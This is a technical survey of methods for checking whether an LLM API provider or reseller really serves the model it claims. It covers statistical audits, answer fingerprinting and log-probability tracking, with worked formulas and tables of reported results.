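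She then counts the answers that still have z above 3. To set a limit on this count, she runs the claimed model on her own machine under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, penalties and word cut-offs, a default system prompt and coarser weights. For each configuration, she simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the 95th percentile of the count. Her limit is the largest of these percentiles, and she flags any endpoint whose count exceeds it. With 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight outliers, depending on the model and the type of request.

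The test's results depend heavily on which configurations are in the pool. TokenRhythm had found that the developer of Qwen applies a penalty against repeated words on its own service. In audits with short answers, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint 26.9 per cent of the time when the pool left out configurations with this penalty, and 3.5 per cent of the time when it included them.

#### Results on real and simulated endpoints

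The evaluation in *API-TAIL* covers two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, at 26 endpoints that TokenRhythm classed as honest. Some requests used fixed settings and allowed answers of up to 30 tokens, and others used the host's default settings and allowed up to 400. At 200 requests, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. TokenRhythm based its classification on the hosts' published information and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting, so an undisclosed substitution would have been recorded as honest behaviour.

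To measure power, TokenRhythm mixed recorded answers from substitutes with answers from its own copy of the claimed model. The table gives the power when a tenth of the answers to 200 requests are replaced.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
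| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model at the same size, and a customer might plausibly worry about that substitution. Power was lowest, at 0.00, with long answers from the developer's own platform.

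More requests did not help in that case. Power was still 0.00 with 400 requests, and only 0.07 when the old release supplied a quarter of the answers. A larger sample would eventually reveal the mixture if it produced outliers at a rate above the limit. The results suggest that it did not, so a longer audit would only make the wrong verdict more certain. Another host's deployment, also named Qwen3.6-27B, was much easier to detect in the same kind of audit, so a power figure for a substitute applies only to the deployment tested.

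The composite null also covers only what the verifier includes in it. One host documents adding its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, even though the pool included a default system prompt. Hosts of Gemma that used four-bit floating-point weights passed with short answers, but the test flagged them in 2 to 53 per cent of audits with long ones. Some of those hosts also ignored the temperature setting, so the weights may not be the only reason they were flagged.

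#### The comparison with earlier tests

TokenRhythm ran its own versions of the MMD and rank-based tests on 200 short answers, with the same pool of honest configurations and the same rule for setting the limit. Both had zero power against a provider that replaces a tenth of its answers. The MMD test had only two answers per prompt from each side in this comparison. A separate check on Qwen was closer to the original design, with ten answers per prompt and a temperature of 1. The MMD test still had zero power against two substitutes, even when they supplied a quarter of the answers.

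These results come from a company that compared its own method with its own adaptations of competing ones. Both earlier tests need known sampling settings, so a mix of temperatures and penalties puts them at a disadvantage. No independent replication appears to have been published.

A later version of *KBF*, which does include the MMD test, gives some evidence of the same problem. The test raised 29 false alarms in 30 trials on honest endpoints with varied system prompts and temperatures. It rejects honest hosts when it is calibrated against one configuration, but calibrating it against many configurations makes it miss the substitution. API-TAIL can keep a low limit because it fits the temperature first. When the temperature was fixed at 1 instead, its power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length.

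### Estimating the share with IRIS

IRIS, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, flags a provider that replaces a customer's requests and also estimates the share replaced. A flag alone doesn't show whether that share is 5 per cent or half. The verifier asks the endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 binary digits, because different models favour different patterns when asked for random output. Before this test, the verifier trains a classifier on such strings from the claimed model and a library of possible substitutes. A string counts as a tell if the classifier gives the claimed model a low enough probability of having written it.

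If f is the share of tells among the endpoint's answers, rearranging the mixture formula gives an estimate of r:

r ≈ (f − α) / (q − α)

As before, α and q are the tell rates of the claimed model and the substitute. Suppose α is 5 per cent, q is 60 per cent, and 18 of 80 answers (22.5 per cent) are tells. The estimated share of replaced requests is then (22.5 − 5)/(60 − 5), or about 32 per cent. If the verifier doesn't know q because she doesn't know the substitute, she can set q to its maximum of 100 per cent, which gives a lower estimate of (22.5 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 18 per cent.

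The next table gives average results for 80 requests. Zhang and colleagues made the mixtures from recorded answers from 17 models. The ceilings come from the formula above, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| Share replaced | Ceiling | Power, substitute in the library | Power, substitute not in the library | Average estimate, substitute in the library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 98% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
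| 10% | over 99.9% | 30% | 32% | 10% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 67% | 61% | 20% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 85% | 78% | 30% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 96% | 91% | 50% |

The average estimates are close to the true values, and the typical error for a single pair of models is about four points. IRIS loses little power when the substitute is missing from its library, because a string only has to look wrong for the claimed model. But the first power column leaves out 54 of the 272 possible pairs, because too few of the substitute's strings would stand out. Many of those pairs are closely related models, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

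#### Choosing the number of requests in advance

The verifier can also use the tell rates to plan the audit. She chooses the smallest share of replaced requests she wants to detect, a false-alarm rate and a target power, and IRIS calculates the number of requests she needs before she contacts the endpoint. For full substitution, IRIS runs a small pilot on known models, measures how quickly errors fall as answers accumulate, and extrapolates. A customer can then learn the likely cost of an audit, or that no affordable audit would work.

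The plans often included too few requests. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent power to detect a provider replacing 30 per cent of requests, and their plans averaged 112 requests. Actual power averaged 73 per cent, and only 17.8 per cent of the pairs reached the target. They attribute the shortfall to calibration, since they had only about 33 answers per pair to estimate the tell rates from.

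Planning also assumes that the provider decides separately for each request. In a simulation with 80 requests, 30 per cent of them answered by the substitute, power fell from 100 to 77 per cent when the same model typically answered about 16 requests in a row. The estimated share was still right on average, but the 95 per cent intervals contained the true share only 35 per cent of the time.

#### A changed temperature or another model

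Zhang and colleagues do not count a temperature change as substitution, so they checked how IRIS responds to one. Changing the temperature strengthens or weakens the model's existing preferences, while another model has different preferences, so a small temperature change should produce few tells. In this table, each change applies to every request, and the estimates are the lower ones, calculated without the substitute's tell rate.

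| Change | Estimated share | Audits that flagged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 0% |
| A nearby temperature | 4% | 8% |
| A much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature zero | 30% | 60% |
| A different reasoning effort | 14% | 61% |
| Another model | 53% | 78% |

IRIS is good at telling a small temperature change from a different model. A temperature of zero is harder to tell apart. A customer who saw only the estimate of 30 per cent might conclude that the provider had replaced about a third of her requests. She could rule that out by reading the answers, because a model at temperature zero repeats itself. One Llama 4 endpoint returned the same 16 digits 80 times.

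IRIS reacts to differences between honest hosts because it compares an endpoint with one reference rather than with a composite null. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish hosts of the same open-weight model in 14 of 15 pairings, which they attribute to numerical precision and low-level software. *KBF* reports that IRIS raised false alarms on 4 of 16 endpoints that served the right model, and in 6 of 30 trials with varied prompts and temperatures. *KBF* was testing IRIS as a competitor, and reports no false alarms for its own method in either experiment. That method, which compares answers to obscure factual questions, detected mixtures 95 per cent of the time only when the substitute supplied at least 15 to 55 per cent of answers, depending on the pair of models.

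### When the provider recognises the test

In all these formulas, r is the share of the verifier's own requests that the substitute answers. The share for other customers can be different. If the provider recognises her tests and sends them all to the genuine model, r is zero for her even if it is 90 per cent for everyone else. With r = 0, the ceiling becomes

1 − 1^N (1 − a) = a

Every response the verifier samples comes from the claimed model, so even the best possible test flags this provider exactly as often as an honest one, whether she sends 200 test requests or two million.

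Cai and colleagues describe this limit for benchmarks and other fixed questions. *KBF* claims no security against a provider that recognises its questions perfectly. Zhang and colleagues say the main open threat to IRIS is a provider that understands what a request is for. IRIS is more exposed than most audits because its requests for random digits are unusual.

The usual response is to make audits look like ordinary traffic. A provider that cannot tell tests from real requests has to treat them alike, so it can pass only by serving the claimed model to paying customers too. Like the rank-based test, *API-TAIL* sends each prompt only once, and it draws its prompts from real conversations, programming and mathematics. *KBF* uses short factual questions that the auditor can generate privately and replace, so a provider can't simply keep a list of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest attaching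 the request for random digits to a real task.

Disguising a test's requests can make the results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reworded their requests for random digits. A classifier trained on answers to the new wording still identified the right model almost every time from eight answers, but one trained on answers to the original wording was right only 50 to 75 per cent of the time. The verifier therefore has to collect new reference answers for each disguise.

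She could even score the answers to her own past requests. API-TAIL needs only the prompts, the answers and the weights, so in principle it could do this, although she would have to calibrate it on prompts like hers. The audit would then send no extra requests for the provider to recognise.

Even this would not guarantee that the result holds for other customers. *KBF* allows for providers whose choice of model depends on the account, the time or the load on their machines, and one customer's audit covers only the conditions under which she sent her requests. She also cannot show that the provider failed to recognise her tests, because a provider that recognised them all would send her the same answers as an honest one. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider, and look instead to hardware that can confirm which model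 it is running.

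## Recognising a model from its answers to short questions

A customer whose endpoint fails an audit will usually want to know which model produced the answers. To find out, she can collect fingerprints of many models in advance and see which one the endpoint's answers resemble most. Short questions suit this purpose because the answers are cheap and she can count how often each one occurs. She can also use the fingerprints to test a provider's claim, but a method that works well for one task can fail at the other.

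### Choosing from a list and testing a claim

Identification picks the most likely model from a registered list, while verification tests whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to serve. Because identification only compares the listed models with each other, the model it picks can still be a poor match.

Suppose the list has three models, which say "heads" 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time when asked to flip a coin. The endpoint serves a fourth model, which is not on the list. It says "heads" 60 per cent of the time, and does so in 120 of 200 answers. The 50 per cent model is about 22 million times as likely to give that result as the 80 per cent model, and the 20 per cent model is even less likely to give it. A classifier that has to divide its confidence among the three listed models would assign almost all of it to the 50 per cent model. But that model would give a result at least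 this far from an even split only about six times in 1,000, so a verification test would reject it. If the customer had paid for the 50 per cent model, identification would wrongly confirm that the endpoint was serving it.

A classifier therefore needs a "none of these" option, which is hard to build. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) left a tenth of their model configurations off the list and trained a detector to flag answers from the missing ones. Of every 1,000 samples, about 96 came from a missing configuration. The detector flagged about 172 samples, but only 39 of those came from missing configurations. The classifier attributed the other 57 samples from missing configurations to ones on the list.

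In 91 per cent of the samples from configurations missing from the list, the classifier's best guess differed from the true configuration in only one attribute, such as the system prompt. The detector worked better when no listed configuration was that similar. It is therefore less useful to a customer who suspects an unlisted model closely related to the claimed one than to a customer who suspects an unrelated model.

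### LLMmap

In 2024, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese released LLMmap, an early identification method that others later used on shadow APIs. It sends a model eight fixed prompts, including knowledge questions, safety-related requests and text that mixes languages. A trained classifier converts the eight replies into a list of numbers and matches it to the nearest stored template. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) credits LLMmap with identifying 42 model versions.

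*KBF* reports a test of LLMmap for verification. KBF's developers added templates for 16 commercial models and passed an endpoint only if the nearest template belonged to the claimed model. This rule raised false alarms on 5 of 16 honest endpoints. When they varied the system prompt and temperature, it raised 19 false alarms in 30 trials and missed 14 of 60 substitutions. They were testing a competitor and had to adapt it for this role, but the rule has an obvious weakness. If two related models have nearly identical templates, small random differences in the replies to LLMmap's eight fixed prompts can decide which is nearer, and the rule sets no limit on how often this causes false alarms. A provider can also learn to recognise the prompts.

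### Counting one-word answers

Later methods repeat everyday questions and use how often each answer comes up as evidence. They work because language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked four models 30 times each for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

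Bruckner's fingerprint uses ten such tasks. The model picks a random number up to 10, a random number up to 100, a letter, a word, a colour, an animal and a city, names its favourite number and favourite colour, and flips a coin. Bruckner put each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and ran each of the 40 combinations 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times for expensive models. A system prompt required one-word answers, and reasoning was turned off. The fingerprint is the resulting set of 40 frequency tables.

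To compare two tables, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is based on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1. For two sets of answer frequencies p and q, with m as their average, the divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

It is 0 if the two models give every answer equally often, and 1 if they have no answer in common.

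Suppose one model outputs "heads" 90 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Their entropies are 0.469 and 1, which average 0.734. Mixing the two equally gives 70 per cent heads, with an entropy of 0.881. The divergence is 0.881 − 0.734, or about 0.147.

Chance alone also produces some divergence. If a model that says "heads" half the time gives 9 heads in one batch of 15 answers and 6 in the next, the divergence between them is 0.029. The verifier has to set a threshold above this noise. In Bruckner's data, averaged over all the combinations, the median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

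#### Error rates

Bruckner collected fingerprints for 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. He compared half of each model's answers with the other half, and with half of every other model's answers. This gave 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons between different models. He reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutions occur at the same rate.

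| Combinations of task and language | Requests | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An error rate of 7.3 per cent is low for a test that uses only a few hundred one-word answers, but it is too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were dishonest, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so most of the endpoints it flagged would be honest.

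The test works less well when the reference comes from a different host. In the original comparison, a randomly chosen honest sample was closer to the reference than a randomly chosen substitute 97 per cent of the time. With a reference from another host of the same model, this fell to 88 per cent. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts and found ten that were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is much further apart than that, so he overstates the result when he writes that these hosts differ more than two distinct models typically do. The largest divergence was 0.716, between two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B. Even GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.392 between Microsoft Azure and OpenAI's own service.

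The fingerprints also contain some information about ancestry. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from that of an open-weight Qwen model, about the usual distance between two samples of one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent. Further training can hide ancestry. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint is closer to those of Qwen models than to that of any Llama model.

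#### Reusing the published fingerprints

Bruckner has published the prompts, all 326,047 responses and the analysis code, with the data on Zenodo, a public archive for research. Collecting the responses cost him $34.44. The data include the time of each response and the host that produced it, so a verifier can use the answers from the developer's own service as her reference. To compare an endpoint with them, she has to use the same system prompt, temperature, token limit and reasoning setting as Bruckner did.

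### Distributional fingerprint auditing

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), a method that gives each audit a p-value. The p-value measures how surprising the customer's result would be if the endpoint were serving the claimed model, which she cannot learn just from seeing that a divergence exceeds a threshold.

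The auditor uses five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, that require the model to choose from a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. She asks the trusted endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the counts. Later she asks the suspect endpoint each question 50 times, for 250 requests in all. She counts answers outside the options in a separate category, so a failure to follow instructions also counts as evidence.

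She then compares the two sets of counts for each question with a chi-squared test. Suppose the trusted endpoint picks A 600 times and B 400 times, while the suspect picks A 20 times and B 30 times. Together they picked A in 620 of 1,050 answers, so if the endpoints were the same, the suspect should have picked A about 29.5 times and B about 20.5 times. The test squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds the four results. Here the total is 7.9, which gives a p-value of 0.005.

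To turn five p-values into one, Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The tangent gives small p-values far more weight than moderate ones. If the five values are 0.005, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, they contribute 63.7, 0.7, 0, −0.3 and −1.4. Their average is T = 12.5, and the combined p-value is 0.025. The result for one question is enough for a rejection at the 5 per cent level, even though the other four p-values are not significant. The method also tolerates some dependence between the p-values, which is useful because all the requests go through the same service.

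A large p-value can also cancel the evidence from small ones. If the last value were 0.995 instead of 0.8, it would contribute −63.7, and the combined p-value would rise to 0.47. The algorithm listed by Miao and colleagues sets a minimum for p-values but no maximum. It also sets a question's p-value to exactly 1 if both endpoints always give the same answer, and the tangent has no finite value there. Implementations should therefore cap large p-values too.

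#### Results and cost

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families. They paired each model, as the claimed model, with each of the other 15 as the substitute, and ran 1,000 audits of each of the 240 ordered pairs. For most pairs, the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest case was Tencent's Hy3 sold as GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. The test also separated models from the same family, including pairs of Claude, DeepSeek and MiMo models.

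For four of the claimed models, they report how often the audit reached the right verdict and what it cost.

| Claimed model | Cost of one audit | Cost of the stored fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.048 | $0.960 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.035 | $0.690 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.014 | $0.280 |
| DeepSeek Flash | $0.003 | $0.060 |

The verdict was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time for all four. This average covers 15 dishonest endpoints for every honest one, so false alarms have little effect on it. A test that caught every substitute but flagged 5 per cent of honest endpoints would still score 99.7 per cent.

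After a rejection, the auditor can look for the substitute among other stored fingerprints. DFA picks the candidate that makes the observed counts most probable. If she suspects that the substitute answered only some of the requests, DFA searches for the most probable combination of candidate and share of requests substituted. In simulations, it identified the right substitute 98 per cent of the time with five answers per question and almost always with 30. When the substitute answered half the requests, the typical error in the estimated share was about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three with 200.

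These simulations are easier than a real audit. The substitute was always on the list, and Miao and colleagues drew its answers from the same stored fingerprint they used to recognise it. A real substitute on another host, with another system prompt, would match its fingerprint less closely.

#### Rejections without a substitute

DFA can reject the claimed model when only its settings have changed. Miao and colleagues changed each model's settings in up to 26 ways and ran 100 audits for each change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed at most 31 per cent of audits after any minor change, such as a neutral system prompt, a slightly different temperature or a shorter output limit, but some of these changes caused frequent rejections for the other three models. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99 per cent of audits after moderate changes, such as a request for answers in lower case or in JSON. GPT-6 Sol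 failed every audit after every large change, such as an instruction to prefer the last option.

As with the distribution tests, a rejection from DFA does not show that the weights are wrong. A customer who only wants to check the weights needs answers that a system prompt is less likely to change.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint") looks for such answers using questions about obscure facts. Most models know common facts, so questions about them do little to identify a model. If a fact is too obscure, a model guesses and gives a different answer each time. Between these extremes are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give different ones. A repeated mistake is useful evidence because the audit checks whether answers match the claimed model's, not whether they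 are correct.

In an experiment with four models, each model repeated its own answers to these boundary questions 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while the other three gave the same answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time. For common facts, the other models agreed 78 to 96 per cent of the time. For facts beyond the boundary, the models repeated their own answers only 39 to 45 per cent of the time.

The auditor has the claimed model write the questions, in 15 fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. One is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and its stored answer is 126 °C. She asks each question again with different settings and keeps only those with consistent answers. Each field has its own rule for when two answers match, such as being within 3 °C for boiling points. She can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

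She then measures how often the claimed model's answers differ from its own stored ones. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 gave a different answer to about five of its 317 questions, or 1.6 per cent. The true rate could be higher because five is a small number, so *KBF* uses the upper end of a one-sided 99 per cent confidence interval, about 4.1 per cent here. An endpoint fails if its answers differ from the stored ones more often than that rate would plausibly produce. If all 317 answers are usable, that means at least 20 differences, or 6.3 per cent. The margin between five and 20 allows for the differences expected between honest hosts.

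#### Controlled tests

The main test covered 16 endpoints from eight model families. *KBF* flagged all 155 substitutions in which the substitute's price class was no higher than the claimed model's. It flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints, and new questions for 28 endpoints in September 2026 produced no false alarms either. If the two sets of tests are comparable, no false alarms in 44 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6.6 per cent.

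The method is less reliable when a stronger model replaces a weaker one, because the stronger model can correctly answer most of the questions that the weaker one can. It missed 13 of 85 such substitutions, ten of them for endpoints sold as GPT-4.1 nano. Few providers would have a financial reason to substitute a stronger model.

*KBF* also accepted all nine hosts that served models with eight-bit or four-bit weights, so a pass does not show that a host uses full precision. A more sensitive test, which compared answers question by question, detected a difference at three of five GLM-4.7 hosts.

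The verdict stayed the same in most tests with hidden prompts and other changes. A prompt that told the model to give approximate answers caused a false alarm, as might be expected, since the method compares numbers. At prices recorded in 2026, an audit cost up to $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, which is cheap but more than DFA costs.

#### The relay audit

The developers of *KBF* then audited six models at eleven resellers, whose names they withheld.

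| Model | Resellers tested | Resellers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together | 16 | 0 |

Some flagged endpoints were more suspicious than others. One reseller's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for the reference. Two others did so only 8 to 9 per cent of the time, close to the limit for a pass.

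Seven resellers sold the Claude models in a cheap and a more expensive version under the same name. The audit flagged the cheap version of Opus at five of the seven and the expensive version at one. This pattern fits substitution, because the cheap version brings in less money to pay for the real model. But the audit can't show the cause, and a reseller might have altered the cheap version's prompts or settings instead.

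### Random sequences and coding habits

Three other methods identify models from a list, using different kinds of behaviour. Richardeau and colleagues ask for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun". They train a classifier on 57 statistics calculated for each sequence, many from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, ask for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in one reply. Their classifier uses how often each number appears and how the numbers follow one another, an idea they developed from the open-source project lm-detector.

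Wang and colleagues work with coding agents, where the agent software adds its own instructions and a direct question may not get the same answer as in a chat. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent three pairs of small programming tasks that show whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification contradicts the tests. Each kind of agent software needs its own set of references.

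| Method | Evidence | Size of the list | Queries | Accuracy if the model is on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *FLIPS* | Random sequences of two symbols | 237 configurations of 25 models | 32 | 77% |
| *One Sequence Is Enough* | 294 integers in one reply | 51 models | 1 | 93% |
| *One Sequence Is Enough* | The same | 51 models | 4 | 97% |
| LIDAR | Actions during programming tasks | 24 models | 6 task runs | 91–99% |

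The accuracies are not directly comparable, because *FLIPS* has the hardest list. It tries to tell apart copies of one model with different temperatures, system prompts or precision. Most of its errors come from confusing such copies, and it rarely gets the underlying model wrong. An adapted version of LLMmap reached only 33 per cent on the same list, partly because LLMmap was designed to ignore the changes that *FLIPS* tries to detect.

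The integer method needs the fewest requests, but it was tested under favourable conditions. Meng and colleagues split each model's answers at random into training and test sets, so both came from the same collection. They did not separately control the system prompts or generation settings, and nobody yet knows how well the classifier works on a service configured differently. They also did not test it on models missing from the list, a case in which LIDAR did worse.

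### What makes a fingerprint fail

Most of these methods have trouble telling closely related models apart. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, a third of the errors were between models from different families when each decision used one reply. With four or five replies, all the errors were between models from the same developer. A few more replies can therefore identify the family, but some models within it remain hard to separate. DFA did better with the related models in its tests, though it had a trusted endpoint for each model and identical settings on both sides.

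A hidden prompt affects the methods to different degrees. In *FLIPS*, the classifier identified configurations 86 per cent of the time when the prompt was one known to make models more harmful, 57 per cent when it gave the model a conservative persona, and 55 per cent when it gave the model a liberal one. A regulator checking whether a service still has the configuration she examined needs a fingerprint that reacts to prompts. For a customer checking the weights behind a reseller's own prompt, *KBF* is the safer choice.

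Reasoning before answering can change how often a model gives each answer, and the user may not notice that this has happened. Bruckner left out models that always reason and discarded 2,486 responses from hosts that had ignored his instruction to turn reasoning off. He also excluded some flagship services that used 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning, because he could not tell what the extra tokens were for. His collection therefore has no fingerprints for many models that customers may want to check. Miao and colleagues kept models whose reasoning they could not switch off and used the lowest setting, while Meng and colleagues merged labels that differed only in reasoning strength. A verifier who uses any of these fingerprints has to match the reasoning mode as well as the question.

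Deliberate imitation is also possible, since researchers have shown that a provider can tune a weaker model to reproduce another model's fingerprint.

Stored fingerprints can go out of date. *KBF* retested its 16 endpoints over several months in 2026. All 16 still matched after seven weeks. By the ninth week, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent, and the same change appeared on the model developer's own service. After 179 days, ten of the 11 endpoints retested still matched. The exception was GLM-5, whose disagreement rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent.

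A reseller that served GLM-5 unaltered in September could therefore have failed an audit against the March fingerprint. Before acting on a rejection, an auditor should put the same questions to the developer's endpoint again, and replace the fingerprint if the answers from that endpoint don't match it either.

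## Evidence beyond text: token probabilities, proofs and hardware attestation

A provider can give its customers more than text to check. It can return some of the token probabilities behind each answer, let the customer fix the random choices, attach a mathematical proof, or run the model on hardware that reports which software it has loaded. All of these need the provider's help, and the later ones generally need more.

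Tests based on text alone can miss a cheap and likely substitution, a copy of the right model with its weights rounded to eight bits. Cai and colleagues tried four ways of detecting such copies of open-weight models.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Train a classifier to recognise each version's writing | 49 to 52 per cent correct (guessing gives 50) |
| Ask the model about itself, 500 times per version | Right about its size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time |
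| Compare benchmark scores | At most half a point apart on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
| MMD test | Power below 20 per cent for the smaller models |

The same kind of classifier had reached about 98 per cent in an earlier study of entirely different models, so rounding seems to leave a model's style almost unchanged. Benchmarks did slightly better than the table suggests. Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent after rounding. But the rounded copy got the same score in all four runs at temperature 0.5, which is odd for random sampling, so that gap may not be reliable.

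### Token probabilities

Some services return each token with the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the most likely candidates for that position. Suppose rounding the weights lowers the probability of "yes" from 62 to 60 per cent. A verifier would need about 4,600 answers to detect this from the text, according to the sample-size formula for benchmarks. The logprob of "yes" falls from −0.478 to −0.511, which she can see in a single answer if nothing else affects the logprob.

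Logprobs can differ even when the weights are the same. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. Cai and colleagues found small differences in logprobs when they ran the same weights on two types of graphics chip and with two inference programs. Even at temperature zero, none of the answers they collected from commercial services for 100 prompts matched their local copy's word for word. They consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software alone but not accurate enough to settle a model's identity, and they give no error rates for the comparison.

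Averaging removes much of this noise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logprobs that come back. They repeat this in two periods, average each token's logprob within each period, and calculate

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and m is the number of different tokens returned. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in May, and −0.56, −1.14 and −3.30 in June. Then S = (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.30)/3 = 0.14. A permutation test turns S into a p-value. This method doesn't need the model's weights, because it compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier outputs.

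Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. The next table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an altered copy scores as more different from the original than another sample from the original does. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
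| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking is clearly cheaper than the algebra questions, but it may not be better overall, because the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. It was much more sensitive to some changes, and reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions reliably detected removals only when one weight in 16 was gone, and the MMD test only when half were. Logprob tracking also detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step moved the weights of one test model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

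Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't tell whether a provider had changed the model or only the machines. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts they asked, declined to give details.

The method works only where a provider returns logprobs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, of which 164 (23 per cent) returned logprobs, for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and every available xAI model. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. Providers can later add or restrict access. Cai and colleagues also listed Nebius as returning none, but Chauvin and colleagues tracked 36 Nebius endpoints later that year. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter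 requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1, which makes one-token checks impossible there.

#### Estimating a model's width

Providers have a reason to limit these numbers. In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, by a fixed matrix with v rows and d columns. This gives one score, called a logit, for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary. The logits can therefore vary in at most d independent directions, and d is usually much smaller than v. For example, if d were 1 and the matrix were the single column (1, 2, −1), every set of logits would be a multiple of (1, 2, −1), whatever the prompt.

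A verifier can work out a model's width, d, from full sets of logits for more than d prompts. She puts the logits side by side in a table and calculates its singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. Real widths are in the thousands, but in a small example with singular values of 900, 700, 400 and 0.02, the width is 3 because the fourth direction contains only rounding noise.

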